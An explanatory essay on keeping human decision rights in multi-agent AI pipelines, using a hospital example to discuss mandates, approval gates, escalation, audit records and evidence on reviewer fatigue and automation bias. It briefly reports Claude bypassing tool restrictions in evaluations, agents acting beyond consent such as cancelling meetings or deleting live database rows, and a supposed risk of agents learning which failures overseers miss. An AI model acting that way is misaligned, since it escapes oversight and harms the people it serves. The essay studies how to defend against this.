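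Anthropic found that some of its training environments had rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company is removing or repairing those environments and extending alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. It also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. In tests, its new tools for detecting and blocking attempts to get around restrictions stopped every reported case, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how the tools would handle new ones.

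Anthropic believes that alignment training alone may not be enough, and that agents also need restricted access and continuous monitoring. The hospital could apply this to the email by withholding the daughter's address from the planning agent until the patient agrees. The agent would then have to ask the patient, no matter how confident it was, unless it could find the address some other way.

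## How is human authority built into a pipeline of many agents?

Withholding the daughter's address keeps one decision with the patient, and a pipeline needs many such arrangements. Its agents pass each other work, information and access, and the patient can lose a choice at any of these handovers.

### What gets lost between agents

The patient tells the clinician that she wants more time, but not if she has to spend it on a ward. Suppose five handovers separate her words from the finished plan. If each preserves her meaning 95 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, her meaning survives all five about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). The figure would be 75 per cent if no two failures ever coincided, and 95 per cent if they always did, for instance because every agent misread the same phrase. The 95 per cent rate is only an illustration, but the loss grows with the length of the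 chain whatever the rate.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how such losses happen. An orchestrator summarises the user's task and passes only part of it to another agent. That agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Each agent may keep an accurate log of its own work, yet no log shows who decided what. In the hospital, the prognosis agent's log contains a forecast in months, and the planning agent's log contains a plan that maximises months. Neither log shows who chose months as the right measure, because both agents received that measure in their instructions.

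*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 proposal by Google DeepMind researchers for how agents should delegate, uses ideas from research on human organisations to explain such failures. One is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current AI models, this covers nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a slightly wrong instruction can pass through a whole chain without any agent questioning it.

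An authority gradient is a large gap in rank, ability or experience. The term comes from aviation, where such gaps led senior crew to assume too much and junior crew to keep quiet. Similarly, an orchestrator might give the records agent too little context, and the records agent might comply without pointing this out. Span of control is the number of subordinates one manager can supervise. In human oversight, it is the number of agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or error. The proposal gives no figure because the number depends on the task. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) also treats oversight of agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas older software needed only commands.

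The proposal also lists eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how anyone delegates it, such as its cost, its duration and how critical it is. Three of them affect decision rights most directly: reversibility, verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference). Booking a scan is easy to reverse, easy to check and hardly subjective, whereas the choice between chemotherapy and comfort care is hard to reverse, hard to check and highly subjective.

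### A written mandate

A mandate states what an agent may do, on whose behalf and until when. The theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the principal from the delegator, who assigns a particular task, and the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The orchestrator assigns the records agent its tasks, but the patient is still the principal. A mandate that names her gives the records agent a basis for questioning an instruction that conflicts with her request.

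Mandates vary in how much authority they give an agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of delegation: full delegation lets the agent act for someone without constraints, scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, and conditional delegation applies only in specified circumstances. The hospital could combine the last two by letting an agent order only chemotherapy drugs, and only once the patient's consent is on file.

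An agent can ignore a mandate that exists only as text in its instructions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) therefore proposes writing the limits into a specification that other software enforces. The specification lists the agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, and limits what they may do and how the pipeline may reorganise itself while it runs. Messages and actions relevant to the rules pass through a separate layer that can block them, so the limits do not depend on an agent choosing to obey them. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype with some of these mechanisms.

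Even an enforceable mandate covers only what its writers thought of. "Prepare a treatment plan" permits a plan that ignores the patient's fear of dying on a hospital ward. Adding detail can make this worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that an agent hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and split any other task until its parts can be checked. That is sensible for reading a blood test, but an agent that kept splitting "find the treatment that suits her" would probably end up with something measurable, such as months of survival, instead of the question she cares about. The paper also states that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify the values. A mandate should therefore name the questions the pipeline must not answer, as well as the actions it must not take.

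### Authority that can only shrink

When one agent creates or instructs another, it should never pass on more authority than it has. Security engineers call this attenuation. *DelegateGuard* (2026) sets out the rule in five parts. The new agent's purpose must fall within its parent's, and so must the kinds of data it can use, the operations it can perform and the destinations it can send results to. The fifth part limits further delegation:

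depth(child) < depth(parent)

An agent with depth 2 can create a helper with depth 1, and that helper can create one with depth 0, which can't delegate. In a worked example, an orchestrator has permission to summarise confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to internal systems. It creates a helper that formats the summary and is allowed to send it only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address to the helper's destinations, the system blocks the change before the helper receives any work.

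*Bounded Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to quantities. Each session starts with a budget that includes a maximum number of irreversible effects, and the budget can only decrease along the chain. Software outside the agents keeps the count. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds that when several helpers work at once, their combined budgets may not exceed what their parent has left. Without this rule, an orchestrator allowed one irreversible action could allow three helpers one each. An agent that needs more authority than its parent has must get it from an independent source.

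OpenAI's Model Spec already forbids models to avoid a restriction by delegating the task, but attenuation would leave them no choice.

Attenuation has gaps, however. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which concerns organisations that share data, points out that a ceiling on access limits what a helper can obtain from the system, but not what it can learn from its parent. A planning agent that can read psychiatric notes can repeat them in its instructions to a helper that isn't allowed to read them. Somebody also has to define what counts as narrower authority. Reading one patient's file is clearly narrower than reading all of them, but it is less clear whether "contact the family" falls within "arrange care at home". Attenuation also doesn't prevent omissions, because a records agent that leaves out the nurse's note stays within its authority.

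The evidence for these designs is also thin. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that several proposals agree on preserving the chain and narrowing authority at each step, but describes this as a "shared design intuition" among a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

### Approving the goal and the plan

Aghion and Tirole found that people who get involved late tend to lose real authority, and someone who approves only a finished document gets involved late. A pipeline can instead require two approvals before the main work begins. The patient approves a short statement of the goal, such as "as much time at home as possible, with treatment if it doesn't mean long stays in hospital". The clinician then approves the plan of work, including which treatments the agents will compare and on what measures. At that stage, the clinician can add days at home to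 the forecast with one line. Omissions are harder to correct later, because if the agents have already discarded comfort care, someone has to notice that it is missing.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the delegating agent draft several ways of dividing a task, estimate the success rate, cost and duration of each, and keep the alternatives in case circumstances change. The paper recommends this for efficiency, but showing the list to a clinician would also let them compare plans instead of seeing only one.

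The agents may later depart from what people approved. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes some systems that let an agent update its own goal in response to feedback and others that keep the goal fixed. The hospital could let agents change the means freely but require new approval for any change to the goal. However, it is not always clear whether a change affects only the means. If a clinical trial is full, the planning agent might classify dropping it as a change of means, but the patient may have agreed to treatment only because of that trial. It would be safer to ask her whenever an option she was told about becomes unavailable.

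Early approval also depends on people being able to say what they want before they see any forecasts. The patient may change her mind when she learns that chemotherapy offers six more months. Her early goal should therefore guide what the agents look for without committing her to a treatment. People can also approve a plan as carelessly as they approve a finished document.

### Gates before consequential actions

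At an approval gate, a person may give permission, clarify something or supply missing information, and the agent must not be able to bypass the gate. For high-stakes work, *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends giving an agent access only when it needs it and only for the current task, with human approval first where appropriate. Routine, reversible work can run on standing permissions. Under this arrangement, the clinician's signature would authorize only one order for one patient, and an agent's attempt to order the drugs without it would fail.

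*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) used simulated medical consultations to test g-AMIE, a system in which only a physician may give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. The system consists of several agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One interviews the patient by text. A second checks the first agent's messages before they are sent and removes any individual medical advice. A third writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician then reviews the case with the full transcript available, makes any necessary edits, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

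Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each run three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career physician. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview. Independent physicians judged the results, and an AI model scored the diagnoses against the true conditions.

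| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews that gave no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Draft message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. A physician could therefore handle about two thirds more patients in the same time, which gives a rough idea of the span of control for this kind of work.

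Few interviews broke the rule that a physician must approve any diagnosis before it reaches a patient. The count is uncertain, though, because three people who labelled earlier conversations for medical advice agreed only 80 per cent of the time. It is much less clear that the reviewers improved the advice. Their edits to g-AMIE's cases made the diagnosis better in about four of the 60 scenarios and worse in about thirteen. The independent physicians approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewers had formal authority, but the agents had much of the real authority over the diagnosis.

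Vedadi and colleagues suspect that part of this is an artefact. Some reviewers shortened notes or prepared them for billing, and the judges may have marked those notes down. The comparison with human interviewers is also partly unfair, because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding advice, and those in the study had no training in it. The study scored management plans against a list of correct next steps, so it didn't test whether a plan suited what the patient wanted.

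In interviews, reviewers complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. Any gate on a value-sensitive choice should include a way to reach the patient, because a clinician whose screen offers only "approve" and "reject" can't ask her whether she minds being on a ward.

### Escalation, and what to do when nobody answers

People have to decide in advance where to put a gate. Escalation rules cover problems that come up elsewhere. They have to specify what triggers a request, who receives it and what happens if that person does not reply.

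In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Southern California used a team of software agents called Electric Elves to help run their own group. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how Friday decided when to act alone. This is the problem of adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies how much it decides for itself and hands control to a person when that seems better.

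In the first version, Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past answers. One predicted what the user would want, and the other predicted whether the user would want to be asked. When the second set told Friday to ask, it waited for as long as it took, while colleagues sat in a meeting room wondering whether the user was coming. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. This led to new failures:

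- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

The time limit had returned control to the agent in the very cases where it had judged that the user should decide. Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence of steps, which could include asking the user, buying time and taking control back. They compared sequences by expected value:

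EU = ∫ P(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt

where P(t) is the chance that whoever has control decides at time t, Q(t) is how good that decision will be, and W(t) is what the delay costs everyone else. Extra terms cover the cost and benefit of buying time.

For example, suppose a decision is worth 10 if the user makes it and 2 if Friday does, and the user replies within five minutes half the time and within twenty minutes 90 per cent of the time. If Friday asks and then acts alone after five minutes, the average value is 6. If it instead responds to five minutes of silence by postponing the meeting once by fifteen minutes, which subtracts 2 for the inconvenience to the others, and acts alone only after that, the average is 8.2. Both figures ignore the inconvenience of the first five minutes, which is the same in either case. Planning ahead also lets Friday postpone the meeting once instead of making fifty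 small postponements.

Scerri and colleagues report that the new version made many thousands of sensible decisions over several months, although they were describing a system they had designed and used themselves. Users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or require the system to ask them first. In the hospital, the equivalent of postponing the meeting is a reversible step, such as reserving a treatment slot without ordering the drugs. If the patient doesn't answer, the pipeline should keep the slot and try another way of reaching her, and never treat her silence as consent.

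In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the response to a failure also depends on whether the task is reversible. If it is, an agent can pass the task to another agent, but a failure in a critical and irreversible task should stop the work or bring in a person. The paper also proposes "liability firebreaks", set points in a long chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority. Software can't pay damages, so in practice the first option needs a company that can. The second option also gives the principal a chance to correct misunderstandings. If the patient confirmed her wishes after the third of the five handovers, and so restored anything the agents had lost, only two risky handovers would remain and her meaning would survive about 90 per cent of the time.

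### Cases that rise through layers of agents

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents handle most of the escalation. One agent chooses which experts a medical case needs, such as a pharmacist or an ethicist, and another assigns each expert agent to one of three layers. The first layer screens the case, the second reviews it in depth and the third resolves the hardest problems. Every agent reports a level of risk, its confidence, its reasoning and whether the case should go higher. Any one agent can start an escalation by flagging the case, and the system can also call in a human clinician.

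This design partly counters an authority gradient, because a junior agent can raise a concern even if its peers disagree. But the layer above can refuse the case and send it back with feedback, as happened with 15 per cent of the cases sent up from the first layer and 30 per cent from the second. If the nurse's note prompted a junior agent to flag a concern, a more senior agent could dismiss it without any person knowing. The hospital could require the system to send flags about a patient's wishes straight to a person and to record every refusal.

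The system did better than the alternatives on four of five safety tests. On medical triage, for example, it scored 62 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the next best method using the same model. Removing agents from the first layer hurt performance the most. Putting the strongest models in that layer and weaker ones above was almost as safe as using the strongest everywhere. This arrangement reverses a hospital's hierarchy, but it makes sense because a problem that the first layer misses never reaches the higher layers.

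The system tended to request human help when its agents were more confident. Kim and colleagues found that the most confident assessments mostly concerned cases the agents rated as high or critical risk, and the risk prompted the request. This finding complements the off-switch game, in which an agent that feels sure has little reason to ask. If the rule depends on the stakes, an overconfident agent will still ask, provided it rates the stakes correctly.

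Six doctors then worked through 20 triage scenarios, deciding for themselves before reviewing the system's decision. On their own, the doctors averaged 52 per cent correct. The system alone was right in 8 scenarios (40 per cent). With the doctors' feedback it was right in 12 (60 per cent), and the feedback spoiled none of its correct answers. The gain comes from four corrected cases, and if feedback were as likely to spoil an answer as to fix it, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight.

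"Right" also has an unusual meaning in this field. In Kim and colleagues' triage test of the whole system, an answer is correct if it matches an assigned ethical attribute, such as fairness or aversion to risk. If they scored the doctors' scenarios the same way, a doctor could lose marks for holding values that differ from the assigned one. The doctors agreed moderately well on how much each case needed human oversight, but hardly at all on whether the system's recommendations were appropriate. They may find it easier to agree that a case needs a person than to agree on what that person should decide.

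### A record of who decided what

The hospital's logs could show that the records agent summarised forty documents without showing that it left out the nurse's note. A record of decisions has to include the question, the options, who decided, which evidence they used and which they set aside. An entry might read "Main measure of benefit: months of survival. Settled by: orchestrator, by default. Not used: nursing notes." A clinician reading this would know that a program had made a decision that belonged to the patient.

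*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes an unalterable record of who delegated what to whom. An agent that can't observe another directly would rely on signed reports. If the orchestrator delegates to the planning agent, which delegates to a helper, the planning agent checks the helper's work and sends the orchestrator a signed report on it, along with its own results. The orchestrator then has to trust the planning agent's ability to check. A signature proves who made a report but not that the report is complete, and an agent that considered the nurse's note irrelevant would leave it out and sign its summary in good faith. The record should therefore link to the original documents, so that a person can check an agent's account of them.

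Contracts limit what a hospital can demand to see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share rules, and from the open internet, which has no central authority. If a supplier runs the prognosis agent, the hospital cannot order a fuller log and has to ask for one in the contract, before it knows which case it will want to investigate.

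Nobody has time to read every patient's complete record, but software can search the records for value-sensitive questions that an agent settled by default and send those to the clinician before he signs. The search will miss any value-sensitive question that no agent recognised, so somebody should also read a random sample of cases in full.

### Pausing, reversing and rejecting

Ferreira separates two ways of stopping an agent. Revoking its mandate ends its authority to act for someone, while shutting it down ends its operation. Different parties may hold these powers, for example when a supplier operates an agent and a hospital holds the mandate. A patient should be able to withdraw her mandate without persuading the supplier to turn off its servers.

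*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* notes that an agent working on a disconnected task may not learn at once that its permission has been withdrawn, and recommends short-lived permissions and live checks for high-risk actions. After a withdrawal, an agent that takes one action every three seconds could take 200 more under a permission that lasts ten minutes, but only ten under one that lasts thirty seconds. However, the system has to renew short permissions constantly, and an agent could lose its access halfway through a task.

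A pause can also be too broad. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has been given from the part it may use at the moment. A warning about one agent can therefore restrict particular operations by the agents below it before anyone formally revokes their permissions. If the clinician doubts a survival forecast, the hospital could stop the planning agent from acting on it while other agents continue arranging pain relief.

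A decision can be reversed only if the pipeline kept the records needed to undo it. The clinician can restore comfort care to the plan if the planning agent saved its earlier list of options. He also needs to know which later steps relied on a faulty step, because correcting the forecast does not release the bed the orchestrator reserved based on it.

A clinician's right to reject a plan means little if no alternative is ready. When the pipeline has prepared only chemotherapy, refusing it delays the patient's care, so the clinician is under pressure to sign. He can refuse one option and move straight to the other if the pipeline has prepared both to the same standard.

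### Decision rights in the hospital

The table below assigns the hospital's main decisions using three criteria: expertise, severity and value alignment. Where more than one criterion applies, the table gives the one that settles who should make the decision. The mechanisms are designs, and most have had little or no testing in real hospitals.

| Decision | Who holds the right | Deciding criterion | What enforces it |
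| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the plan should aim for | Patient | Value alignment | She approves a written goal before the agents start, and only she can change it |
| Which records are relevant | Records agent, though the clinician can overrule it | Expertise | Read-only access; a list of what it left out, with links to the originals |
| How long she is likely to live with each treatment | Prognosis agent, for diagnoses on which the hospital has tested it | Expertise | A mandate limited to those diagnoses; other cases go to an oncologist |
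| Which treatments are medically suitable | Clinician | Expertise | A gate that shows every option, including those the planning agent rejected |
| Chemotherapy or comfort care | Patient | Value alignment | No agent can order drugs or reserve a bed until the record contains her choice |
| The dose | Planning agent up to a set maximum; pharmacist above it | Severity | A fixed limit in the ordering system; escalation beyond it |
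| Releasing the drug order | Clinician | Severity | A permission that covers one order and expires the same day |
| Whether to tell her daughter | Patient | Value alignment | The agents don't have the daughter's address until she agrees |
| When to book a scan | Orchestrator | Severity (low, since anyone can rebook) | A standing permission; staff check a random sample |
| Who gets the last bed | Hospital committee, through a general rule | Value alignment | A published rule that agents apply but can't alter; objections go to a person |
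| Whether to pause the pipeline | Patient, or anyone treating her | Severity | A block on new actions; short-lived permissions for every agent |

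## Do human reviewers catch what they are there to catch?

Several rows in the hospital's table depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. The clinician has to see that a treatment doesn't suit the patient, and the pharmacist has to see that a dose is too high. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases made its diagnoses worse more often than they improved them. That result is discouraging, but nobody had given them a known error to find. Anthropic published a stricter test, with planted errors, in August 2026, when it announced that its automatic check would become the default in Claude Code.

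### One dangerous command

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Their task included approving or refusing the agent's actions. Partway through each session, the on-screen text of one request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

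Anthropic also counted the cases in which the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Of the 116 commands that the check missed, the testers caught about six, or 5 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. A hospital that has a clinician review what an automatic check lets through therefore can't assume that the clinician will catch the usual share of mistakes, because the ones that the check misses may be the hardest to see.

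Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users mostly chose which mode to work in and the percentages cover only flagged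 sessions. If the software flagged automatically checked sessions at more than 2.6 times the rate of manually approved ones, such harm could be more common with the automatic check across all sessions.

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and deleting a database in a test environment does no harm. Engineers guarding their own systems would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent. But by Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of real users had at some point switched the requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about command-line instructions.

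A dangerous command also differs from a value-sensitive choice, because anyone who understood the command would refuse it. The check is weaker where the answer depends on what the user wants. In an earlier article, Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the check had let through, and in most of them the check had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has asked for a tidier set of proposed changes, but may not have agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An 89 per cent success rate on obvious dangers doesn't show how often the check would notice that a patient had never agreed to chemotherapy.

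### Plans and prompts

Claude Code users refuse 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action, but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may exercise judgment when deciding what to do, but stop when asked whether to allow the next step. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a request may show one line of code whose purpose is hard to guess. If people do review plans more carefully, the patient and the clinician have a better chance of influencing treatment by approving a goal and a plan of work than by approving each order.

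The two percentages can't establish this. Someone who refuses 3 per cent of requests has a 39 per cent chance of refusing at least one out of sixteen, so users may intervene about as often per task either way. Plans may also contain more mistakes than single actions do, and some users may reject a plan only to change a detail. Approving 97 per cent of requests doesn't prove carelessness either, because if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

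Most importantly, no one deliberately included a bad plan, so the 39 per cent could include most of the plans that deserved rejection or very few of them. Researchers could test this by showing clinicians a treatment plan that conflicts with a wish recorded in the patient's notes and counting how many send it back.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explained in 1983 why such results are likely. Designers automate most of the work and leave the operator to watch for faults and deal with whatever the machine can't handle. The operator gets no practice at the job he may suddenly have to take over, and the watching is exhausting. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the need for training, although its buyers may expect to need less.

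Rare errors make the job harder still. If one plan in a thousand is seriously wrong, a clinician who signs forty plans a day will see a bad one about every five weeks. In the meantime, the plans he approves turn out the same whether or not he reads them. The hospital also bought the software because it forecasts better than he does, yet it asks him to judge the forecasts.

Even attentive reviewers can miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but twelve of the other forty were wrong.

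| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The artificially high error rate could make the figures misleading in either direction, because it gave the radiologists more reason for suspicion than a good product would, but also more errors to miss.

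Experience gave fuller protection in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which included brain scans on which an AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63 per cent of the time without the AI, but only 23 per cent of the time when they saw its false alarm. Very experienced readers did so 63 per cent of the time in both conditions. The experiment had only nine readers, and the result concerns false alarms, which an expert can dismiss by examining the marked spot. A clinician has no such spot to examine when a records agent leaves out a nurse's note.

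### Taking over the answer

Cognitive surrender goes beyond automation bias because the person stops working on the question. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles whose tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

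In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time.

People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

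The 80 per cent figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have reached the same answer unaided. Those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. By these figures, people with the assistant would do better than people without it as long as it was right more than 36 per cent of the time, so using it was sensible for anyone who only wanted correct answers. But a reviewer is there to catch the AI's errors, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it.

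Incentives and feedback helped, but only partly. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. With a faulty assistant, they got 46 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 31 per cent in the control group. But they were also more accurate on the one puzzle that each participant attempted without the assistant, at 64 per cent compared with the control group's 42. So a faulty assistant still lowered their accuracy at least as much as it lowered the control group's.

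A hospital would struggle to match even those conditions, because nobody can tell a clinician a minute after he signs a plan whether it was right. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that puzzles with one correct answer are a narrow test, and they observed each person only once. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a related July 2026 paper, reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. That would matter for escalation, which often starts when a reviewer admits being unsure.

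### Does skill fade?

Bainbridge's argument also implies that operators will lose skills they no longer use. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known medical evidence. It covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The tool ran only on certain days, so the researchers could compare how the same endoscopists performed without it before and after it arrived. The endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before and 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

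The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out other differences. For more than a third of patients, the records did not give the reason for the examination. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but looked less carefully once they were used to the tool's help. The average number of advanced growths found per examination hardly changed.

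A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a similar tool. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they had the tool and 27.2 per cent after it was gone. The seven less experienced ones found such polyps in more patients while they had the tool, 39.5 per cent compared with 31.9 per cent. After it was gone, they did about as well as they had at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

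The Norwegian trial was larger and planned in advance, but it had no control group, and the less experienced endoscopists were still learning, so their improvement could hide a loss of skill. The two studies also conflict less than they appear to, because a fall from 28 to about 24 per cent among experienced endoscopists would fit within both margins of error, though the studies counted slightly different growths. Hospitals have good reason to keep measuring how their staff perform without AI, but there is no good evidence yet that a few months of using it will severely damage their skills.

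### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi combine these findings to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent requires attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task. The overseer usually has their own work to do with the agent, and must also follow its plans, tool use and reasoning, which it produces faster than anyone can read. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. They also get less practice at the work itself.

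They add that the AI could also get worse. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next user's review even worse. An agent might also learn which failures its overseers tend to miss. In the hospital, a planning agent that learned from signatures might find that plans with one option are signed faster than plans with two.

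Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's records contain some evidence of adaptation, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than beginners did. But an interruption isn't necessarily a caught error, and the testers' decline within a single session was the opposite of adaptation.

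Others expect better explanations and fuller logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a person needs judgment to use an explanation, and that explanations can be wrong or can anchor a reviewer to the AI's answer. They add that no interface relieves a reviewer's exhaustion. Others argue that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on people's preferences, a popular way to pursue it, depends on raters who are fallible too and tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

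Their case is strongest on fatigue within a session. Their evidence of lasting harm is weaker, because some of it concerns people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and the colonoscopy results conflict. The feedback loop is a plausible risk that they do not claim to have observed. Sharma and colleagues found that one model Anthropic uses to score answers did little to encourage users to hand over their judgment, so approval-seeking training need not always go wrong. The paper also doesn't rule out Anthropic's own alternative for routine actions, which is to have software that doesn't tire do the reviewing.

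### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

If people often fail at oversight, a rule that requires it may do harm as well as waste their time. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposed laws and official guidance. He found that the documents rarely cited evidence that people could do what the policies asked, and that most research suggested people could not.

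His second objection, which builds on this, is that a promise of human review can make an algorithm acceptable when the agency would otherwise have had to defend it on its merits. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". Suppose an agency's software wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people. Officials who catch errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers would reverse about 14 of the refusals and approve the other 86, leaving those people without benefits.

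The agency and its supplier can then blame that official when someone discovers a mistake. The Straits Times column quotes Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this position, "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The column concludes that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it.

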